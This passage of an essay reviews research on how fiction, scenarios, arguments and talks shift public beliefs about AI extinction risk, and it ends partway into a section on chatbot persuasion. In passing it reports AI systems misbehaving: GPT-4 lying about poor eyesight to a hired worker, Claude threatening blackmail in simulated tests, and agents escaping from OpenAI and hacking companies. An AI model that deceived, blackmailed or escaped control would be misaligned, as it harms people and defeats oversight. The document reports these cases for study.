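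In three of Green and Brock's four experiments (2000), American students read a true story about a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. The students rated how absorbed they had been and answered questions about beliefs that the story implied but never argued for. In all three experiments, the more absorbed half gave higher estimates of how common fatal stabbings are, by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. They also tended to favour tighter restrictions on psychiatric patients, though less reliably. In one experiment, the students circled anything in the text that seemed false, and the more absorbed half circled about 4 passages on average, compared with between 10 and 11 for the others.

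This fits the idea that absorption lowers people's guard, but noticing false notes could also make it hard for a reader to get absorbed. In their fourth experiment, Green and Brock therefore changed how absorbed people were. Some students read a story about a starving boy and his dog, stranded on the ice, who refuse to kill each other. One group read it as they would for pleasure, while a second had to look for words too hard for a child of about nine. On a seven-point scale of agreement with statements about loyalty and friendship, the first group averaged 4.86 and the second 4.65. Students who had read no story, or an unrelated one, averaged 4.50.

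The two groups of readers differed in their beliefs by about a third of a standard deviation. The readers who hunted for words also remembered slightly less of the story, and in one of two checks for this, the difference in beliefs was statistically uncertain. All the readers were students, and they answered straight after reading, so the experiments can't show whether the beliefs lasted. Green and Appel (2024), reviewing later research, describe people as changed "at least temporarily".

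Stories presented as fiction persuaded students about as well as stories presented as fact. Many students in the early experiments forgot how their story had been presented, but the result held in the fourth experiment, where nearly all students remembered.

The murder story came from a doctor's book about what happens to the body when people die. The doctor was not making a case about psychiatric patients, and one murder is very weak evidence about them. Readers who came away more wary of such patients had learned this without a stated premise that they could examine and reject.

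### The Day After

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas City and nearby Lawrence. About 100 million people watched. *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012) describes how both sides of the debate over nuclear weapons expected the film to change minds. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze held viewing parties, and one boasted that ABC was giving their cause $7 million of advertising. Conservatives predicted hysteria. Doctors cleared their diaries for the next day, but the helplines for distressed viewers received few calls.

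Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, ran national random telephone surveys on the night *The Day After* was broadcast, both before and after the film. Views on nuclear weapons and nuclear war hardly changed. The one surprise was a patriotic reaction that helped President Reagan, even though the film contradicted his officials' claims that Americans could easily survive a nuclear war.

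Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before *The Day After* was broadcast and again afterwards, and found substantial changes. In the second survey, people thought they were less likely to survive a nuclear war and had less desire to. The salience of nuclear war also changed. People had less faith that their own political actions could help prevent a war, yet they were more likely to say they would take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had seen the film. Many of the changes also appeared among people who had not watched it. Schofield and Pavelchak attributed this to the publicity and controversy around the film, though other news in those tense weeks could have contributed.

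The two studies are compatible. *The Day After* showed what a nuclear war would do to ordinary families, and people's beliefs about that changed. But supporters of a nuclear freeze and supporters of deterrence already agreed that nuclear war would be terrible, and Reagan said that this was "why we're doing what we're doing". To choose between the two policies, viewers also needed a view on whether fewer weapons would make war less likely, and the film didn't give them one.

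Viewers filled the gap with their existing views. A television news programme followed two families with opposite views on disarmament. Both thought the film was against deterrence. One welcomed it as a slap in the face for complacent people, while the other dismissed it as propaganda, and neither could point to any part of the film that supported their view.

Polls from 1982 had put support for a freeze as high as 80%, so the film also had few people left to convert. A survey on the same night would miss any slow change of mind. But results were similar for *Amerika*, a 1987 series about a Soviet occupation of the United States under a United Nations flag. According to EPPC (1987), a conservative think tank, 49% of people surveyed before the series thought the UN was doing a good job, compared with 50% of viewers surveyed afterwards.

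### Robots, tools and thieves

For *Scary Robots* (2019), Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal asked a representative sample of 1,078 British adults about eight common stories of what AI might do. Four were hopes, and each had a matching fear.

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| AI helps people live much longer | People lose what makes them human |
| AI frees people from work | AI makes people redundant |
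| AI provides company and entertainment | People prefer machines to one another |
| AI gives a country power and security | AI turns against its makers |

The best-known stories in the survey were about automation, followed by those about AI becoming more powerful than people. Only the stories about longer life and freedom from work aroused more excitement than concern. When asked what AI was, 42% of respondents gave a plausible definition and 25% thought it meant robots. The survey can't show that films caused these responses, because people who fear machines may remember frightening films better.

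Chatbots have since given people a different picture. In *From Tools to Thieves* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues collected more than 12,000 responses over a year from a representative sample of Americans, who described AI with a metaphor of their choice. The answers fell into 20 main types, ranging from helpful tools to thieves. On the whole they portrayed AI as warm and competent. Over the year the metaphors became 34% more human-like and 41% warmer. (*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) tests whether human-like wording itself changes people's views.)

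The two studies used different questions in different countries, so they don't show that affection has replaced fear. One person can hold both pictures, and the wording of a question may determine which comes to mind.

### AI 2027

The best-known recent story about AI, *AI 2027* (2025), was meant as a forecast. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues drew on trends, war games and expert advice, and they wrote a story because they thought claims about the future are often too vague to discuss. *AI 2027* describes the next few years of AI development in detail and has two endings. In the "race" ending, a superintelligent AI kills most people with biological weapons. The "slowdown" ending is more hopeful.

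Kokotajlo told the interviewer Jasmine Sun that most fiction is dangerous to learn from, because its makers aren't trying to represent reality. The scenario *AI 2027* comes with separate research on its main assumptions, including what goals future AI systems will have. A reader who doubts a step can look up the reasons and dispute them, so the scenario is partly an explicit argument. Vice President JD Vance has said he read it. Almost a million people visited its website in the first weeks, according to *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* by AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario. The visitor count doesn't show how many people also read the research.

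A story needs one sequence of events, even when its writers think many are possible. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AI to match human abilities, but that their median estimates were somewhat later. Adding detail can also make a story seem more likely, even though it makes the story less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations. Forecasters who considered a break together with a Soviet invasion of Poland gave it a higher probability than those who considered a break for any reason. The first can't be more likely, because every case of it is also a case of the second. *AI 2027* contains dozens of such details, which make the story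 easier to picture but the exact sequence less likely.

Readers may also take away a lesson the writers did not intend. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* says that many people took the scenario as a warning about competition with China, although the danger in the story comes from AI that its makers failed to make safe. This is one critic's impression, but it resembles what happened with *The Day After*. Fear of losing to China may make people want to build AI faster, rather than slow down as they might if they feared losing control of it.

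Researchers do not seem to have tested how reading *AI 2027* affects people's beliefs. The nearest attempt, *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, asked 42 people from an online group interested in AI risk to estimate the chances of cooperation between the United States and China. About half first imagined being president and hearing of a Chinese breakthrough in AI. The sample was too small and unusual to settle much.

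*The As-If Machine* (2026), a larger study of other subjects, suggests when a story is likely to change attitudes. Some participants wrote a personal story about a distant policy risk with an AI's help, while others read a ready-made one. The co-written stories shifted attitudes to protecting satellites from hackers by 0.54 standard deviations more than the ready-made one did, but attitudes to science funding by only 0.16 more. One suggested explanation is that people had firmer views on science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage and divided people more by ideology. Nuclear weapons were an even more familiar dispute in 1983. If this explanation is right, a scenario about AI would have had more influence in 2023 than it has now that liberals and conservatives have begun to disagree about it.

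Documentaries combine stories with expert testimony. *The AI Doc* (2026) follows its co-director Daniel Roher, an expectant father, as he tries to understand AI's dangers and promises, according to Dartmouth's *AI's Future Depends on Today's Choices* (2026). In Green and Brock's terms, he is someone viewers can become attached to. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, Techdirt complains that the film "absorbs the panic rather than investigates it". No before-and-after survey of its viewers appears to exist, so its effect on them is unknown.

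### The hostile robot

One argument for stories is that people can't worry about something they can't imagine. "Loss of human control" is abstract, but a film can show what it would mean for a family in Kansas. Schofield and Pavelchak's results suggest that a film can change how people see the consequences of a danger, even one they have long known about.

Stories can also give people the wrong idea of how AI could become dangerous. In many films, a machine becomes conscious, resents its makers and attacks them. The argument that humans could lose control of AI requires only a capable system whose goals differ somewhat from human ones, not consciousness or hatred. Someone who expects a hostile robot may find a friendly chatbot reassuring, although its friendliness is little evidence of what a much more capable system would do. They may also support the wrong precautions, such as a ban on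 armed robots, which would do nothing about an AI that gains power by writing software and persuading people.

The same person has trouble defending the belief when someone challenges it. If a colleague points out that computers don't feel resentment, the person loses their only reason for the belief, even though the explicit argument never relied on resentment.

Some critics also dismiss the danger as something out of a film. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes the technology critic Paris Marx, who calls apocalypse scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that advertises AI companies' products and distracts from more ordinary harms. The audience at one of Marx's talks laughed when Wennerberg asked why opponents of data centres and people worried about extinction seemed so disconnected.

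Calling a story fiction may do little harm if its events are plausible and nobody is ridiculing them. Green and Brock's students believed a story about a murder in a shopping mall as readily when it was labeled fiction as when it was labeled fact. *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, a later study of 152 students, found that readers who thought a story was more realistic were also more absorbed by it. People who think superintelligence is absurd may never get absorbed enough in a story about it to be persuaded.

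Others worry that people take the stories too seriously. *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral* (Pearl, 2026) notes that share prices dipped after the firm Citrini Research published a scenario about mass unemployment among office workers in 2028. Investors had a financial reason to check the premises, though some may have sold only because they expected others to.

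### When the examples are real

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), an essay by Amanda Gefter, argues that tales of AI trying to survive, seize resources and manipulate people reveal more about people than about language models. Gefter begins with a story the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on television. In his account, OpenAI's GPT-4 could not solve a captcha, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, so it hired a human through the website TaskRabbit and lied about having poor eyesight. Gefter calls this account "wildly misleading". The test's organisers had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model, although GPT-4 did come up with the excuse.

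If people tell these tales because they express old fears, the tales' popularity is not evidence that they are true or false. Myths all over the world describe great floods, for example, and rivers do flood.

Events in 2026 have made it easier to discuss the danger without fiction. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a post marking a year since the book of that name, describes AI agents that escaped onto the internet from inside OpenAI and later hacked other companies. Such cases are evidence that AI systems can pursue goals their developers did not want, which is one premise of the loss-of-control argument, but they don't show that the systems could defeat humanity. Most people will also hear about these cases as stories, and a retelling can leave out awkward details, as Harari's did.

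A real case may still help listeners take imagined ones seriously. The opinion research firm Engagious tested messages on small groups of conservatives and liberals in summer 2026. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the most effective sequence began with familiar problems such as jobs and harm to children, went on to the OpenAI incident, and only then raised future catastrophes. Focus groups can't show how much the incident itself contributed. Measuring that would take an experiment in which some people heard the same sequence without the incident.

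## Arguments for extinction risk put to the public: three tests

A film or news story about an escaped AI agent leaves most of the reasoning to the audience. Three groups of researchers have instead spelled out the case for extinction risk and compared people's views before and after. One group used a few numbered sentences, another used several pages of articles, and the third held a public event lasting about an hour.

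### Ten arguments and one about music

In 2024 AI Impacts tested ten arguments on about 570 Americans over four rounds, with 500 people in the main round. AI Impacts recruited them through Positly, an online service for finding survey participants. Each person went through four steps:

1. They estimated how likely it was that very advanced AI, if humanity developed it, would cause humanity "to go extinct or be substantially disempowered".
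2. They read one argument that AI might threaten humanity.
3. They said whether they understood it, what they thought of it, and how compelling it was on a scale from 1 to 5.
4. They gave their estimate again.

Some people read an eleventh, sham argument, which was only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. AI Impacts introduced it in the same way as the others. If the real arguments work because of their content, they should raise estimates more than the sham does.

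The objections in the table come from AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. Participants in the main round did not see the objections.

| Rise in estimates | Argument | Main idea | An objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | Human non-alignment | People who agree today might, with far more power, choose futures that others would find catastrophic | This applies to anything that gives people power |
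| Largest | Catastrophic tools | AI speeds up the invention of other dangerous technologies and puts them in more hands | Technologies that dangerous may not be feasible soon |
| Largest | Loss of control via speed | Events move too fast for people to make real choices | AI may speed up human decisions too |
| Middle | Second species | Humans dominate other animals through superior abilities, and AI will surpass those abilities | Elephants are much cleverer than beetles but have not clearly dominated them |
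| Middle | Competent non-aligned agents | AI systems have goals that conflict with human ones, and the skill to achieve them | The same reasoning seems to apply to corporations |
| Middle | Loss of control via inferiority | People hand most decisions to AI because it makes them better | People don't usually lose power to software that outperforms them |
| Smallest | Powerful black boxes | Nobody understands how AI systems work inside, so powerful ones could do great harm unexpectedly | People have long used biological products without fully understanding them |
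| Smallest | Multi-agent dynamics | AI intensifies competition, which can lead to results nobody wants | AI's effect on competition is unclear |
| Smallest | Large impacts | AI will have very large effects, and large effects bring large risks | Electricity has large effects too |
| Smallest | Expert opinion | Typical experts put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at around 0.4% to 5% | Most of these experts have no proven skill at forecasting |

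People began with an average estimate of 24% and a median of 11%. After reading, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. Across the ten real arguments, the average rise was about 1.3 percentage points.

This is weak evidence that the arguments had any effect. Out of 500 people, roughly 100 moved up and 75 moved down. If all 175 had been equally likely to move up or down, a split at least that uneven would happen about 7% of the time.

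Percentage points also make an argument's strength hard to judge, because the same argument should move people by different amounts depending on where they start. When *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* was posted on the forum LessWrong, a commenter proposed using odds instead. An argument that doubles the odds of catastrophe should raise one person's estimate from 50% to 67% and another's from 1% to about 2%. For someone who starts at 24%, a rise of 1.3 points multiplies the odds by only 1.07.

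Some of the change in people's estimates was probably inconsistency. People answered by typing a number, moving a slider or pressing a button for a range such as 5% to 25%. Those with the slider changed their answers most, in both directions, and AI Impacts points out that it is hard to set it to the same spot twice without remembering the number. People with buttons gave much lower estimates even before they read an argument. Two of the buttons were "less than 1%" and "1–5%", which may have made low answers seem more normal, much as differences in wording led pollsters to different results in 2023.

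The sham argument had the third-highest rating for being compelling but ranked third from the bottom at raising estimates. People may have meant that it was a good argument about music. Average ratings for all eleven arguments fell between 2 and 3 out of 5, and the ratings had little relation to whether people changed their minds. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut an estimate of 26% to zero. Someone who chooses messages by asking people which ones they find convincing could easily choose ones that don't change minds.

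### Why the ranking is mostly noise

With 500 people and eleven arguments, about 45 people read each one. If 20% of a group that size raise their estimates, the standard error of that figure (how much it typically varies by chance) is √(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 45), or about 6 percentage points. Even if all eleven arguments were equally persuasive, the most and least successful would typically differ by about 19 points. For example, 30% of readers might raise their estimates after one argument and 11% after another. An organisation that chose its message from the top of the table would therefore be choosing mostly by luck.

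Some evidence suggests the ranking isn't pure noise. Nathan Young and his co-writer at AI Impacts thought the arguments about black boxes, multi-agent dynamics and large impacts were among the weakest, and all three finished among the bottom four real arguments. Three arguments picked at random would all finish there about one time in 30. This is weaker evidence if the two writers chose those three after seeing the results.

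A survey would need about 1,100 readers for each argument, or 12,000 for all eleven, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 25%. Online surveys can be that large. The three experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* had 10,800 participants, though they tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms.

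The argument from expert opinion ranked last, which surprised AI Impacts because people use it so often in public. A commenter noticed that the text gave 5% as an example of what experts believe. Someone who trusts experts and had just answered 24% has a good reason to lower their estimate, so some of the people who did so may have fully accepted the testimony. Citing a named expert with a much higher estimate might have raised estimates instead.

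### What happened when readers saw the objections

In the first round, AI Impacts listed objections under each argument. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. When AI Impacts removed the objections in later rounds, more people raised their estimates than lowered them.

AI Impacts compared different rounds and did not randomly assign who saw objections, so the rounds could have differed in other ways. But the reversal is too large to be due to chance. Among people who changed their estimate, 25% raised it in the first round and 57% raised it in the main one.

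Perhaps people learned more from the objections than from the arguments. Most Americans have heard that AI might be dangerous, and their first estimate already reflects that, but few have heard why a particular argument for it might fail. People also read the objections last. A simpler possibility is that people take any list of objections as a sign that the matter is in dispute, whatever the list contains. Some LessWrong commenters thought the objections were poor. If so, even poor objections were enough to cancel the effect of the arguments.

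A commenter on the survey suggested following each objection with a reply. If the mere existence of an objection lowers estimates, a reply might cancel that and leave only the effect of the argument. AI Impacts had not tested this, so its readers had to judge for themselves whether an objection succeeded.

### Seven pages of warnings

For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Betty Li Hou and colleagues gave people much more to read. They mainly wanted to know whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it. Between January and May 2026 they randomly gave Americans with no background in computer science one of five packets, each with seven or eight pages of excerpts from three published texts.

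Four of the packets were neutral explanations. Two covered large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and two covered the recommendation systems that suggest films and products. For each subject, one packet described the system in human-like terms and the other in mechanical terms. For example, one group read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and another read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

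The fifth packet was a set of warnings. It contained:

- part of a white paper by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, on dangers such as AI systems whose goals drift or that seek power;
- a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who left Google and warned of its dangers;
- an Anthropic report on simulated tests in which its model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair.

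After each text, people answered three questions about it. Hou and colleagues dropped anyone who answered fewer than seven of the nine correctly, which left 815 people, 97 of whom had read the warnings. So Hou and colleagues, unlike AI Impacts, had some evidence that people had understood the texts.

They measured the effects with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The first hypothesis is that reading the packet made no difference to the average answer. The second is that it changed the average by some unknown amount, and the researchers have to specify which amounts are plausible. For answers on a five-point scale, Hou and colleagues used a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of half a point, so that small changes in either direction were likely and changes of more than a point were not. The calculation is then:

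Bayes factor = probability of the data if there is a change ÷ probability of the data if there is none

A factor above 1 favours a change, and one below 1 favours no change. Multiplying the factor by the odds a person gave a change beforehand gives their updated odds. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely should, after seeing a factor of 37, put the odds of a change at 37 to 1, a probability of 97%. Hou and colleagues call anything between one third and 3 inconclusive.

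| What people judged, before and after the warnings | Bayes factor | Probability of a change, for someone who started at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| AI's overall effect on society | 147,324 | Over 99.99% |
| How well testing can make AI safe | 36.9 | 97% |
| Whether AI will put human experts out of a job | 2.6 | 72% |
| Whether humans could lose control of AI | 0.68 | 41% |
| How responsible developers are for harm | 0.31 | 23% |
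| Replacement of human workers, six questions combined | 0.14 | 13% |

People who read the warnings rated AI's effect on society less favourably, by an average of 0.40 points on the five-point scale, while readers of the neutral packets rated it 0.05 to 0.13 points more favourably. The warnings also lowered confidence in safety testing by 0.32 points, while the neutral packets raised it. The gap of about half a point in views of AI's effect on society is large for something people read in well under an hour.

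Average agreement with statements about losing control fell in every group, which is odd because much of the packet was about that risk. The likely reason is that Hou and colleagues used different statements before and after. People first rated mild ones, such as that humans may rely too much on AI for important decisions. Afterwards they rated strong ones, such as that humans may be unable to turn off sufficiently advanced AI, and people agree less with strong statements.

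Agreement fell by 0.14 points among people who read the warnings, compared with about 0.35 among those who read about language models and about 0.72 among those who read about recommendation systems. The recommendation group is a poor comparison, because someone who has just read about film suggestions may find it absurd that nobody could switch such a system off. Compared with the language-model group, the warnings seem to have raised agreement by about 0.2 points. The sample was small, so the study needs repeating, but the published verdict of "inconclusive" probably understates the warnings' effect.

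The finding that beliefs about work did not change also needs care, because the combined score mixes what people expect with what they want. Three of its six questions asked whether AI would match doctors, match teachers or replace human experts, two asked whether people would prefer AI doctors and teachers, and the sixth concerned AI as a substitute for human company. A frightening text might well make people expect more replacement but want less of it, and the two changes would cancel out. There are hints of this in the results. The share who expected AI to put experts out of work rose by 9 percentage points and the share who would prefer an AI doctor fell by 6, although neither change was conclusive. In any case, the questions people answered about the texts covered topics such as goal drift and blackmail, and learning about those gives a reader no obvious reason to revise a forecast about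 teachers.

Human-like wording made little difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two subjects, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. They suggest that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. This is weak evidence against the view that a speaker's manner matters more than the premises, because changing a few verbs alters only a small part of manner. The warnings were also far more dramatic than the neutral packets, and no participant read a calm version of them.

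The study also can't separate the effect of explicit argument from that of testimony, because everyone who read the white paper also read about Hinton and the blackmail tests. *AI x-risk in the news*, which describes earlier before-and-after tests of news items about extinction risk, suggests that items from reputable sources raise concern more. In the test of an item from *The Economist*, typical concern rose by more than 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Hinton's reputation may therefore have affected readers as much as any reasoning in the packet. A follow-up could give each of the three texts to a separate group and question the groups again a month later.

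### An evening at Harvard

AI Impacts' participants and Hou's could not ask questions, but the roughly 180 people at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026 could. The speaker was Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction by AI. He made his case in about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that models trained on human writing may be better placed to grasp human values. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

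Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, matched the anonymous answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event. The main question was how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. People chose from seven ranges. The average estimate, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved to a higher range, 6 moved to a lower one, and 54 did not change their answer.

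| How much people had heard of the arguments | Number | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One person had heard nothing.) The middle ranges were 20 points wide, so a move from 42% to 58% would show no change, and a move from 59% to 61% would look like a 20-point change.

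Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 in favour of an upward shift. This resembles a Bayes factor but favours an upward shift more strongly, because it compares an equal chance of moving up or down with whichever split fits the data best, in this case 29 to 6. The best-fitting split always does at least as well as an equal one. A Bayes factor that gave equal weight to every possible split would be about 590. The difference matters more for the ten self-described experts, two of whom moved down while none moved up. Kestin and Soares give a ratio of 4 to 1 for a downward trend among them, but any two people who moved in the same direction would produce that figure, even if they did so by chance.

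Even a factor of 590 shows only that more people raised their estimates than lowered them. Without a control group, the survey can't show why. Spending an hour thinking about any danger might raise people's estimates of it, just as naming AI seemed to bring extinction to mind in YouGov's poll. People who have just applauded a speaker may also want to agree with him, though the anonymous survey should have reduced that pressure. A better test would randomly assign people to hear either Soares or a comparison speaker, who could discuss another subject or criticize his book.

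The audience was also far from typical. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Their average estimate was twice that of AI Impacts' participants, though the assumption that companies would go ahead unimpeded may explain some of the difference. About half of the attendees are missing from the matched results. If unimpressed attendees left early or skipped the second survey, the true average change was smaller.

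Both researchers in the study were on stage, and one was there to persuade the audience, which is a reason to want an independent replication. They did publish the experts' results with the others, and they discussed most of these weaknesses themselves.

People who had heard the arguments before moved much less than newcomers. Applause and social pressure do not easily explain this difference, since they should affect everyone in the room. The difference would be expected if the premises changed people's minds, because only newcomers were hearing them for the first time. Another explanation is that people who have thought about a subject for longer have firmer views and resist pressure better. People also reported their familiarity only at the end, when those impressed by the talk might have concluded that they had known very little before.

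Newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Kestin and Soares interpret this as people gaining clarity. But the more strongly people opposed GM food, the better they thought they understood it, and the less they knew on average. Hou and colleagues tested whether people understood what they had read. Nobody tested the Harvard audience, so the newcomers may have learned the argument or only become more confident.

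The people at Harvard had an hour, compared with a minute or two for AI Impacts' readers, and they heard objections together with replies. Their estimates rose by 6 points instead of 1.3, and the objections did not lower them. This fits the commenter's suggestion about replies and the GM food experiments, where weeks of lessons did more than a list of arguments. But the audiences and questions were so different that the comparison is only suggestive.

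If newcomers do change their views most, the same talk might have less effect now. All three tests had finished by September, when, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people discovered that leading AI researchers routinely calculate the risk of human extinction. But many people may still be new to the argument itself, since hearing that a researcher puts the risk at 20% isn't the same as hearing the reasons.

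### Do sceptical experts know the arguments?

AI experts disagree about extinction risk too, and some people who worry about it suspect that the sceptics have never studied the case for it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who had worked in machine learning or done graduate work in it. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Respondents rated how well they knew eight technical terms, four of them from AI safety. The safety terms included "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running, and "scalable oversight", ways of supervising AI more capable than its supervisors.

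Experts who knew less about the ideas tended to worry less. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the others. Those who knew more about instrumental convergence tended to agree less that claims of catastrophic risk are overstated (a correlation of −0.23).

Field suggests that scepticism may owe more to unfamiliarity than to disagreement with the premises. The correlation is too weak to support this suggestion, since the two measures share about 5% of their variation. About ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them recruited from a single fellowship. They knew the terms well and were far more worried than everyone else, so they could have produced much of the correlation by themselves. Only about 10% of those Field contacted replied, so the sample may not represent AI experts.

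Causation could also run from worry to knowledge. People who fear catastrophe have a reason to read about it and pick up the vocabulary, much as people who had heard of nanotechnology tended to be those who already liked technology. People can also hold an idea without knowing the term for it. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, yet 51% agreed that self-preservation drives would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. At Harvard, familiarity with the arguments was not significantly linked to people's estimates before the talk.

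Field's survey included a small experiment that addressed the question more directly. Each expert read one of four randomly assigned texts. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to show that the texts had any effect. By that stage 87 experts remained, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Still, it gives no support to the idea that reading a few pages makes sceptical experts worried.

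### Weak arguments or weak writing?

People who want the public to understand extinction risk disagree about why short arguments have had so little effect. Some blame the writing. Linch, who reviewed earlier introductions to the subject in 2026, thinks most of them make a simple case complicated. Linch criticises them for too much detail, elaborate analogies, answers to objections that only insiders would raise, asides about how the writer differs from other writers, a science-fiction tone, and jargon.

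AI Impacts' texts have some of these faults. Its argument about black boxes describes developers as "repeatedly modifying random systems in the direction of desired behaviors". Readers who already know how companies train AI will recognise the process, but others have to work out what the phrase means before they can judge whether the process is dangerous. A plainer version might be: "Nobody writes down the rules that a chatbot follows. Its developers adjust it over and over until it gives good answers, and they can't see in detail why it gives them." The black-box argument was among the least effective of the ten, while the argument about music, which needs no technical knowledge, was rated among the most compelling. One commenter on LessWrong asked why AI Impacts was trying out its list on a specialist forum, and whether it had followed any established advice on communicating risk.

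A pilot study by Wilson gives some support to those who blame the writing. People read a three-minute explainer built on an analogy by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a child inherits a company and has to hire an adult to run it but has no good way to tell honest candidates from schemers. Afterwards, 52% said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% said they were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. Both figures are far higher than the 20% who raised their estimates in AI Impacts' survey. But people report concern much more readily than they change a probability, and participants who had just read a warning about superintelligence could guess which answer its writer wanted.

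Others find fault with the arguments themselves. A LessWrong commenter who was worried about AI wrote that none of the ten explained that worry very well. Some of the experts in Field's survey understood their texts but rejected them. One complained that the writer had extrapolated a trend, when many trends level off, and another saw no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". The first would need a reason to think the trend will continue and the second would need evidence, and plainer wording would supply neither.

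The number of readers who change their minds is a poor measure of how well someone has explained a subject. If an argument is weak, readers who aren't persuaded have judged it correctly, and a more persuasive version would mislead them. Asking readers afterwards what the premises were and which one they doubted would help. AI Impacts did ask people what they thought of each argument, but found many of the replies hard to reconcile with the changes in their estimates of the risk.

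Shorter and simpler texts also have a drawback, because they leave objections unanswered. It takes one sentence to say that building something much more capable than people might be dangerous, but a reader may immediately wonder why nobody could switch it off, or how software could hurt anyone. Answering every such question produces the crowded introductions that Linch dislikes, while leaving the answers out means that readers meet the objections elsewhere, without a reply. Linch's ideal is to deal with an objection so subtly that readers never notice it, but Linch admits to managing this for only a few. Even when this works, readers may not recognise the objection when a colleague raises it, or remember that they have read an answer.

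## Chatbot conversations: when facts and reasons change minds

Writers have to guess which objections readers will have, but in a conversation people can say what they doubt and get an answer. Researchers have had chatbots argue with tens of thousands of people, and the results include some of the strongest evidence that explicit reasons change minds.

### When people weigh the reasons

In the 1980s the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed that persuasion can take two routes. On the central route, people think about the reasons they hear, so only strong arguments persuade them. On the peripheral route, they save effort by relying on cues, such as whether the speaker is an expert. People take the central route when they have both the motivation and the ability to think about the message.

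Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman tested this idea in 1981 on 145 students at the University of Missouri. The students heard a proposal that everyone should have to pass a general exam in their main subject before graduating. The researchers randomly varied three things:

| What varied | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | Next year, so the students would face the exam | In ten years, long after they had left |
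| Arguments | Statistics and other evidence that such exams raise standards | Quotations, opinions and anecdotes |
| Source | A national commission on higher education | A class at a local high school |

Students who expected to take the exam responded to the quality of the arguments and hardly at all to their source, while students who would be gone by then responded mainly to the source.

If people treat AI like other subjects, they are likely to examine an argument about it more closely when they think the outcome will affect them. A translator might study the reasoning behind a forecast about AI translation but judge a claim about human extinction by who makes it.

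The experiment does not establish what makes an argument strong. Petty and Cacioppo chose their strong arguments by testing which ones prompted favourable thoughts in similar students, so "strong" partly meant "persuasive to people who think about it". A chatbot can also produce many arguments in seconds, and their number can itself act as a cue. In a 1984 experiment, Petty and Cacioppo found that students with little at stake were more persuaded by nine arguments than by three, even when the arguments were weak.

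### Eight minutes with a chatbot

Conspiracy theories are a hard test for explicit argument. Many psychologists thought that people believe in them to satisfy needs such as certainty or control, in which case evidence should make little difference. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts had failed because they did not answer each believer's own evidence. Their experiments had four steps:

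1. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and explained what had convinced them.
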